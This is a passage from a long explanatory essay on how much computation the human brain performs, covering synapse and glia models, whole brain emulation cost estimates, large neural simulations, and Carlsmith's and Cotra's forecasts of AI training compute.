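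At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store about 60 to 600 terabytes; at 0.25 bits, they would store about 3 to 30 terabytes. The number of bits per synapse affects how much memory a computer needs but hardly affects how fast it has to be. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program performs one addition, whether the synapse has 26 possible strengths or two. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

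A synapse may hold more than one number, however. With only one, a synapse that changes easily soon loses old memories to new experiences, while one that resists change learns too little. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model that eases this trade-off by giving each synapse several internal variables, which behave like the water levels in a row of connected tanks. The level in the first tank is the synapse's current strength, and experience changes it quickly. The other tanks are larger and connected by narrower pipes, so their levels change slowly and keep a trace of earlier experience, which gradually pulls the first level back toward its earlier value.

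Carlsmith very roughly estimates that such a synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single weight. Even a factor of 30 would only raise his estimate for arriving spikes from 10^13–10^15 FLOP/s to 3 × 10^14–3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The true factor may well be near the bottom of that range, because slow variables don't need frequent updates. If each variable changes half as fast as the one before it, and the program updates it half as often, all the variables together take less than twice as much computation as the first alone. In 2018, Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables to each synapse of an artificial network, and their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

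Other researchers have simplified models of the synapse's chemistry. *Markov Chain Abstractions of Electrochemical Reaction-Diffusion in Synaptic Transmission for Neuromorphic Computing* (Wagner, Bartol and colleagues, 2021) replaces a detailed simulation of molecules reacting and diffusing at a synapse with a small set of internal states. *Volterra representation enables modeling of complex synaptic nonlinear dynamics in large-scale simulations* models only how a synapse's outputs depend on its inputs. In a simulated neuron with 1,000 synapses, this model ran about 50 times faster than a model of the chemical reactions.

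### Memories inside the cell

Most proteins at a synapse last only days or weeks, but memories can last decades. Hayer and Bhalla (2005), in *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic*, used computer models to show how a synapse could stay strong while its molecules are replaced. In their model, receptors already at the synapse help bring in more, so a synapse with many receptors replaces the ones it loses, and a synapse with few stays weak. CaMKII forms a separate switch that also survives the replacement of its molecules.

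Some neuroscientists propose that neurons store memories outside their synapses, for example in RNA or in chemical marks on their DNA. In 2018 David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. The researchers then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, which then also withdrew for longer, about 40 seconds. Blocking the enzymes that put certain chemical marks on DNA prevented the effect.

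Evidence also comes from single neurons in mammals. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained Purkinje cells in ferrets to pause their firing at a set time after a stimulus began. The stimulus was a steady series of pulses to the cell's inputs. Because the pulses carried no information about when to pause, something inside the cell seems to have stored the interval.

Critics of the slug experiment reply that the animals acquired only a general jumpiness. The injected RNA might have made their sensory neurons easier to excite without transferring the memory of a particular event. It is also hard to see how molecules in one cell could record a face, because the brain represents a face with many neurons. The molecules would need to change how the cell responds to particular other cells, which synapses already do. The ferret result is harder to dismiss, but a time interval is a very simple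 memory.

If the proposal is right, it would raise estimates of the brain's storage much more than estimates of its speed. Suppose each neuron could store a billion bits in marks on its DNA. The brain would then hold 10^20 bits, about 20,000 times as many as 10^15 synapses would hold at 4.7 bits each. But processes involving genes are slow. Carlsmith cites a review that describes a cell's response as "rapid" if it starts copying a gene into RNA within minutes. If every neuron changed a million of its bits each minute, the whole brain would make fewer than 2 × 10^15 changes per second.

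### Glia and other slow signals

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, insulate axons, supply neurons with nutrients and clear away used neurotransmitter. Thagard wrote that the brain has 10 to 50 times as many glia as neurons, a common belief at the time. A 2009 count that Carlsmith cites found about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, or roughly one per neuron.

Glia also take part in signalling. Star-shaped glia called astrocytes wrap around synapses, and their calcium rises in response to activity there. This rise can spread to neighbouring astrocytes as a wave. Thagard cites experiments in which these waves released glutamate and changed the firing of nearby neurons. In another experiment, a substance from glia made neurons release transmitter more readily.

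*Engineering calcium signaling of astrocytes for neural–molecular computing logic gates* reports AND and OR logic gates that engineers made by adding a gene to astrocytes. This doesn't show whether unmodified astrocytes compute anything similar in a brain.

Signals between astrocytes generally take seconds, so simulating them may add little computation. A computer that tracked the influence of glia separately at each of 10^15 synapses, updating it once per second with ten FLOPs per update, would need 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within the neuron-level range. At the same update rate, reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would require a million FLOPs per update.

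Hormones and other chemicals that spread through the brain are slow too, with effects that can take from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. They are also imprecise, since one release may affect a large group of cells. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such global signals may be very important to how a model works but add little computation. A program can calculate a hormone's level once and apply it to millions of neurons. Thagard could therefore be right that hormones shape human thought but wrong that they greatly raise the estimate of the brain's processing power.

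Slow processes may still take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Carlsmith that they might be numerous and complex enough for their combined demands to be large. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits of neurons, said that the separation between fast and slow processes partly reflects the limits of experiments and models, and that the two interact in real brains. Both points are reasons to keep some uncertainty about glia and hormones, but neither implies a particular number.

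### Kurzweil and Myers on the genome

In August 2010 Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers argued publicly about whether genes and proteins make the brain too complicated to copy. Kurzweil had claimed in a talk that the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. The genome has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

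3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes

Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 megabytes. He attributed half of this to the brain. Those 25 megabytes are equivalent to about a million lines of program code.

Myers replied on his blog that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and the conditions under which cells make them, rather than a design for the brain. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells signal to each other and respond to their surroundings. He compared the genome to data and development to the program that uses it. Deriving a brain from the genome would require working out how the proteins interact in all of these cells, and biologists at the time couldn't reliably predict how even a single protein folds.

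Kurzweil answered that Myers had relied on inaccurate press reports. He had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. He still planned to study the brain itself, and he expected this to succeed within two decades, not within one as some reports said. He argued only that the brain's design contains limited information and is therefore highly repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one small arrangement of neurons billions of times. He agreed that an adult brain contains far more information than the genome, because it has learned from its environment.

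The storage figures for synapses support this last point. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's connections hold at least two million times as much information as Kurzweil's 25 megabytes. The genome can't list the strengths of individual synapses, so they must come from general growth rules, chance and learning. If much of this information is learned, engineers wouldn't have to program it by hand.

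But Myers was right that a million lines of code is a misleading measure of the engineers' task. The genome relies on the chemistry of a living cell, much as a short program can rely on a huge library of existing code. Engineers who don't use living cells have to replace whatever part of that chemistry the brain's abilities depend on. The AI system AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting the shapes of single proteins, which weakens one of Myers's examples. Predicting how thousands of kinds of protein interact in billions of developing cells is still much harder.

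The length of a program is also a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run. A few lines of code can search for the prime factors of RSA-240 by trying every possible number, but the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. A brain with a 25-megabyte design could therefore perform either 10^15 or 10^23 operations per second. Myers's reply doesn't raise the estimate either, because the interactions he described mostly build the brain over months and years, and a machine that already had the finished wiring wouldn't need to repeat them.

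## What it would cost to simulate a brain at each level of detail

Engineers who can't design a mind could try to copy one by scanning a brain, building a software model from the scan and running it on a computer. This is called whole brain emulation. If they could emulate one good computer scientist, they could run a thousand copies of her, and faster computers would let the copies think faster. The copies could then design better computers to run on. This would start the feedback that I. J. Good described, even if nobody understood how intelligence works.

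Sub-neuronal processing matters more to brain simulation than to any other route to a singularity. Moravec could replace a retina with an edge-detecting program because he knew what a retina does. People who copy a brain without understanding it can't take such shortcuts, because they don't know which details it relies on. If microtubules or proteins contribute to the brain's decisions, the copy must include them or something with the same effects.

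### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain. For eight of them, they estimated the computing power needed to run the copy in real time and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy it. They gave two dates for each of the eight because the price of computing had fallen faster for supercomputers than for ordinary computers. The processing power a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 3.7 years on supercomputers and every 6.4 years on ordinary computers.

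| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
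| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Each figure is a product of three numbers. For metabolism, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10^16 compartments and track 100 substances in each, which makes 10^18 concentrations. They allow 1,000 FLOPs to update a concentration and 10,000 updates per second:

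10^18 concentrations × 10^3 FLOPs × 10^4 time steps per second = 10^25 FLOP/s

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that these are rough guesses. Many substances in a cell change slowly, and a program that updated them 100 times per second would need only 10^23 FLOP/s. The estimate for single molecules is huge mostly because it assumes 10^15 time steps per second, about how often a program has to recalculate the motion of atoms.

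The spiking row contains a slip. Its factors are 10^15 connections, 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. But even 10^18 is probably too high, because it assumes that the program updates every synapse every millisecond. Elsewhere Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for a program that updates each neuron at every step but handles a synapse only when a spike arrives:

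FLOPs per simulated second = (c × N ÷ dt) + (d × F × N × p)

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron takes c FLOPs, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes d. With 10^11 neurons, time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the program performs 10^15 updates and 10^15 deliveries per second. At 10 FLOPs each, that is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the figure in the table.

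Prices have since fallen at a rate between the two forecasts. A million dollars should have bought 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019 under the supercomputer trend, but in 2020 it bought a hundred V100 processors, or about 10^16. It should have bought 10^15 in 2023 under the trend for ordinary computers, but Kurzweil's price data imply about 10^17. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months from that 2023 level, a million dollars will buy enough to simulate the spiking network in about 2027, electrophysiology in 2045, metabolism in 2058 and single molecules in about 2138.

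### Which level a copy would need

A program can imitate a pocket calculator without simulating its electrons, because small changes in the currents don't change the ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid doesn't have it, because small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large ones exactly requires simulating the small ones.

Emulation depends on the brain having scale separation at some level above the atom. It might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. It might also occur between single molecules and their concentrations, if a cell responds only to how many copies of a protein are active. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. That result is a reason to keep single neurons in the model, but it doesn't show whether anything smaller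 matters.

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that a copy of a brain would need a level of detail between the spiking network and metabolism. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to model protein complexes, but that later ones could mostly leave them out once researchers understood the basics. John Fiala, whose list of levels Sandberg and Bostrom adapted, thought a spiking network was the simplest model that could capture what is specific to an individual brain. He thought a model would probably have to be at least as detailed as the metabolism level to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute.

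The poll is weak evidence, partly because of who took part. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, all of whom had accepted an invitation to discuss what would make emulation feasible. A neuroscientist who thought the idea hopeless, or who believed that every molecule matters, would have had little reason to go. Some participants, such as the economist Robin Hanson, weren't neuroscientists. Even in this group, the consensus ranged from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At sixteen months per doubling, the two ends of that range are 31 years apart.

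The poll has influenced later forecasts anyway. A 2014 model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, estimates when brain emulation will arrive. It samples the required level of detail from a probability distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology because of the workshop consensus, so any bias in the poll also biases the predicted dates.

Microtubules show how much the computation needed to simulate a brain could depend on scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom assign Tuszynski's estimate of 10^28 operations per second to the level of single molecules, where they estimate that simulation requires 10^43. If each tubulin dimer followed a simple rule like those in Hameroff's early models, a program could apply the rule without simulating the atoms, and might need only about 10^28. It would need vastly more if the rule depended on how the atoms moved.

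Sandberg and Bostrom give no figure for quantum interactions, the last of the eleven levels. They suspect that physical limits on scanning a quantum state could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They also assume that nothing non-computable in the brain affects behaviour. If Penrose is right that something non-computable does, emulation on an ordinary computer would fail at every level.

### Markram's two estimates

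Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project, which built detailed models of rat cortex. At a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in 2011, he said that computers might be able to simulate a whole human brain, cell by cell, by 2023. According to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011), he thought this would take about an exascale machine, which runs at 10^18 FLOP/s.

That equals Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network, although Blue Brain's neurons are far more detailed. Each has many compartments with their own ion channels, which puts the simulation at the level of electrophysiology, for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^22. Much of the difference could come from the number of compartments, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron with one to five compartments takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. At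 that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which an exascale machine could supply.

Older simulations needed much more computing power. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each on a Blue Gene supercomputer. The machine had about 1,045 FLOP/s available per synapse and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that rate, simulating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in real time would need 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures overstate the arithmetic the model needs, because they include any machine capacity the program didn't use. Even so, Markram's figure seems optimistic for the software of the time, unless he was willing to run the simulation hundreds of times slower than real time.

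Markram estimates that a molecular simulation would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is about 25 trillion times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating single molecules, but close to their estimate of 10^30 for simulating the locations of protein complexes. He therefore probably had in mind a simulation of how molecules react, without modeling the motion of every atom.

Markram's date passed without a cellular simulation of a human brain. In 2024 the Blue Brain team published a model of part of the rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

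### How large simulations have become

Simulations with simpler neurons have reached the size of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a spiking network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier human-scale model, the Digital Brain, had as many neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulations with more detailed neurons have been smaller. Another group used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses.

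CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 that its nodes can reach. Moving data is a large part of the problem. The messages that carry spikes between processes average 357 bytes, while the network links are efficient only for packets of several thousand bytes. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected processing power to be a more serious obstacle than memory, but memory was a problem for CerebroSim too.

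Like Izhikevich, Feng and colleagues save memory by recreating synapses from a formula whenever the program needs them. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that this makes a model poorly suited to emulation. A formula can produce a plausible network, but a particular person's synapses reflect what that person has learned, so the program would have to store them. CerebroSim is the size of a human brain but isn't a copy of any particular person's. Its wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows the main connections between regions but can't resolve individual synapses.

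Large networks have often run much slower than real time:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | Simple spiking | 4.2 million |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments | 5,942 |
| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple spiking | 10 |
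| Golosio and colleagues, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Single point | 15 |

The last row covers a model of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran it on 32 V100 processors. They project that their method could handle 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale machine.

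A simulation's speed depends partly on what researchers want. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers usually choose the largest model that fits their computer and then simulate a few seconds of activity, so a slow run may not matter to them. Speed would matter for a singularity, because a simulated copy of an engineer that ran fifteen times slower than the living person would take fifteen years to do a year's work.

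### Models built from a complete wiring map

Researchers simulating the fruit fly's brain can now use its mapped wiring instead of inventing it. The FlyWire project mapped the adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, from electron microscope images. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used a standard neuron-level model, took the strength of each connection from the map and guessed from each neuron's transmitter whether it excites or inhibits others. They fitted only one number, a factor that scales the strength of every synapse, using known responses to sugar.

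The model was correct on 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check against experiments. Many of these were about which neurons respond to a taste, or whether silencing a neuron would disrupt feeding or grooming. The model has no dendritic branches, protein chemistry or hormones, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. This is good evidence that, for simple circuits like these, the wiring matters much more than anything inside the neuron. But a copy of a person would need much more than this model, which doesn't learn and was tested only on behaviours close to reflexes.

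Correcting the fly map took 33 person-years, and correcting a map of a human brain at the same rate would take about 20 million. Software has since reduced the main kinds of error at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it could make larger maps affordable. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Images of a whole brain would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

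Even a complete map would leave out most of what a sub-neuronal model needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but very little about which receptors and ion channels it has or where they are. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model as two largely independent problems. Sub-neuronal processing would make both harder. To copy the brain at the level of proteins and gene expression, researchers would need to know the starting values of 10^19 concentrations and how each one affects the others.

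### What 302 neurons suggest

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Computing power isn't the obstacle to emulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology works out at 10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10^13 for the worm, which is less than one V100 processor provides. Modelling its metabolism would take about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which 300 V100s could have supplied in 2020 for about $3 million. Adding proteins would raise that to 3 × 10^17, which the Fugaku supercomputer can provide.

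No simulation yet does everything a real worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to find its preferred temperature. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body, which moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical source. Its developers could check their model neurons against recordings from only five representative cells and had to estimate the properties of the others.

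Researchers lack data on what the worm's neurons do. Nobody has measured how the ion channels behave or how strong the synapses are for most of them. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Recordings of neural activity are scarce too. In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict the neurons' activity. The predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated, from how quickly the errors fell as they added data, that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

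The worm's wiring has been known for four decades, but it hasn't been enough to simulate the worm. The best evidence suggests that what is missing lies outside the neuron, though someone who believes in sub-neuronal computing could take the gap as support. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. A model could include these signals without simulating the proteins inside each cell.

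The worm may also be a poor guide to human brains. Many of its neurons produce graded responses instead of spikes, and it seems to depend unusually heavily on chemical signals outside synapses.

In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help settle how much detail a copy of the worm needs. They want to stimulate every neuron in many combinations and measure how each one responds, until they can derive a rule for each neuron's output given any input. If a model built from those rules predicted the behaviour of new worms, copying a worm wouldn't require simulating the chemistry inside its neurons. If the model failed despite plenty of good data, the case for modelling proteins would be much stronger.

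## From a brain estimate to a forecast of AI training

Companies build AI systems by training artificial networks on examples, not by copying brains, so they don't need to know which details inside a neuron matter. But forecasters still use brain estimates to predict how much computing power this training will take. They have to guess how large a network must be to match human abilities, and the brain is the only system known to have all of them.

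Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report with a forecast of AI training in mind. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on the forecast and needed an estimate of the brain's processing power as an input.

### How Carlsmith combined the evidence

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) outlines the four methods Carlsmith used. The first adds up the computation needed to model the signals cells send each other. The second finds a part of the brain whose job a program can do and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and the fourth compares communication between neurons with communication in computers.

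He relies most on the first method, which is a sum of three terms:

total FLOP/s = neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

For neuron signalling, he allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that arrives at a synapse, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire. Both allowances lead to the same range:

(10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOPs) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

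10^11 neurons × (100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A million FLOP/s per neuron is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a cell's ion channels but ignores its shape. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think even this model is more detailed than necessary. A million FLOP/s is also enough to model a neuron with ten non-linear branches, which takes 121,000 FLOP/s, but not the smallest ELM neuron, which takes about 10 million.

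Carlsmith considers learning a significant source of uncertainty, but he thinks it could fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. For other signalling, such as hormones and glia, he asks whether it would add much to a total that may already reach 10^17, not whether it matters. He thinks it wouldn't, because each of these signals is slower than ordinary neuron signalling, less precisely targeted, less common, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

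This sum includes sub-neuronal processing only to the extent that a model needs it to predict the signals a cell sends. If microtubules turned out to matter, the estimate per neuron would have to rise by the amount of computation needed to reproduce their effect on those signals. That could be far less than the 10^15 operations per second that Hameroff counts in each neuron.

The second method gives a wider range. Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and movement, but it also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Artificial networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith multiplies this by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether he compares neurons, volume, energy use or something else, and gets 10^16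 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He gives these numbers little weight because he is unsure how the networks would scale to a million output cells, and because they may use far more computation than the task requires.

He also tried the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises images, takes about 10^9 FLOPs to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much computation as the program uses:

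10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

He calls these assumptions "very made-up", but we can run the calculation in reverse to see what a high estimate would imply. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s and recognition takes the same share of it, matching human recognition would take 10 million to 100 million times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses. A gap that large is hard to believe, even though programs like this one make mistakes that people don't and sort pictures into only about a thousand categories.

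| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from artificial networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, all assumptions | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, by Christiano's comparison | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, by AI Impacts' comparison | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

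### Why he discounted the highest estimates

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

He found the reasons to go below his main range stronger than the reasons to go above it. Neurons are noisy, and many of them seem to do the same job. The brain also had to be built from cells that grow and feed themselves, and evolution could not start again with a better design. He knew of evidence for higher numbers too. Exact timing might matter more than he assumed, dendrites and learning might take more computation, and the seven-layer network that imitates a single cell implies about 2 × 10^21.

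Another of his reasons is that this way of counting gives too high an answer for computers. A digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and counting every switch of each one as an operation would greatly overestimate how much arithmetic the multiplier does. Hameroff's count of tubulins could be too high for the same reason, even if tubulins do compute.

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted doubted that models within his range could capture what neurons do, and some weren't convinced by the energy argument. Marder and Marblestone had both questioned the idea that slow chemical processes add little.

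Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample. He found some of them through recommendations and professional connections, and he suspects the selection favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. This is a good reason to treat "less than 10%" as a loose figure. It matters less for estimates like 10^26, which can be assessed using the brain's energy supply rather than expert opinion.

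Researchers haven't settled on a narrower range since then. Values in recent papers run from 10^15 FLOP/s, the low end in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), to more than 10^18 FLOP/s in the 2025 paper on a neuromorphic architecture of the brain. The 2025 paper assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate.

### From running a network to training one

Carlsmith's work fed into *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast of when someone could afford to train a single AI model with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra calls this transformative AI, or TAI, and pictures a model that could raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30%.

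She starts from a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplies it by ten, because she expects today's designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. The model would then use about 10^16 FLOPs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. A model that reads a thousand times as fast as a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds every second.

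Next, Cotra estimates the number of parameters, the numbers that a network learns, which roughly correspond to synaptic weights. In most networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOPs each time the network processes an input. She combines this with how fast people read, speak and react, and settles on about 30 FLOPs per parameter per subjective second. That gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

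A network with more parameters needs more training examples, and the length of each example depends on the task. Cotra calls this length the effective horizon. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A program that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately. If a model has to learn new professions as efficiently as a person does, it might take months or years of experience to tell. Her formula is:

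training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of FLOPs per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The exponent means a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

We can check the exponent against one of Cotra's own examples. She estimates that training a small network to master unfamiliar video games in an hour would take 2 × 10^25 FLOPs and cost about $200 million. The formula gives this result for 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second and a horizon of 3,600 seconds. (The calculation as she prints it uses 10^11 for the number of parameters too, which would give 4 × 10^26.)

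### The six anchors

Cotra didn't know which biological comparison to trust, so she used six, which she calls anchors, and gave each a probability. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 32 years, that is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the estimate by about a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes of 32 years. Babies may also be born with evolved knowledge, such as a rough sense of what faces look like. She still gave this anchor a probability of only 5%. If training were that cheap, she argued,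 some company would probably have done it already, or at least be making far more money from AI. Her final median is 10^28 because she ruled out amounts that companies had already tried and reduced the probability of amounts they could easily have afforded.

Three anchors use the formula above and differ only in the horizon. Cotra thinks the longest horizon may be necessary, because evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over whole lifetimes. But she lists several ways to shorten it. People can reward a model for behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Skills that a model learns on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about 20 minutes, and its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

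The genome anchor replaces the number of parameters with the 750 million bytes in the human genome, the same figure Kurzweil used. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes and didn't have to set each synapse separately. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters for its speed. She adds that if this anchor were right, a network that could master new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

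For the evolution anchor, she adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Nearly all of it comes from tiny creatures such as nematode worms:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOPs

One concern is that the evolutionary anchor in Ajeya Cotra's report leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, so it may not be a safe upper limit.

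| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOPs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with allowances | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, horizon of about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
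| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training takes even more computation than the evolution anchor suggests. Putting the central values into the formula gives about 2 × 10^32 for the short-horizon anchor, twenty times Cotra's median. The two figures probably differ because she combines whole probability distributions instead of single values.

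### What a higher brain estimate would do

In the hardware argument, a thousandfold increase in the brain estimate raises the computing power required a thousandfold. In Cotra's three brain-sized anchors, the same increase multiplies training compute by about 250,000, because the estimate sets both the FLOPs per subjective second and, through them, the number of parameters. If the brain estimate rises by a factor of k, training compute rises by a factor of k × k^0.8, or k^1.8.

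The table applies this to Cotra's medians. The first lifetime row is the plain calculation. The second includes her factor of a thousand but not her later adjustment for what companies could already afford.

| Anchor | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^18 | 10^21 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, no allowances | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^30 | 10^35 |
| Lifetime, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 10^30 | 10^33 | 10^38 |
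| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 × 10^36 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^50 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^45 | 2 × 10^54 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 3 × 10^43 | 6 × 10^48 | 6 × 10^57 |
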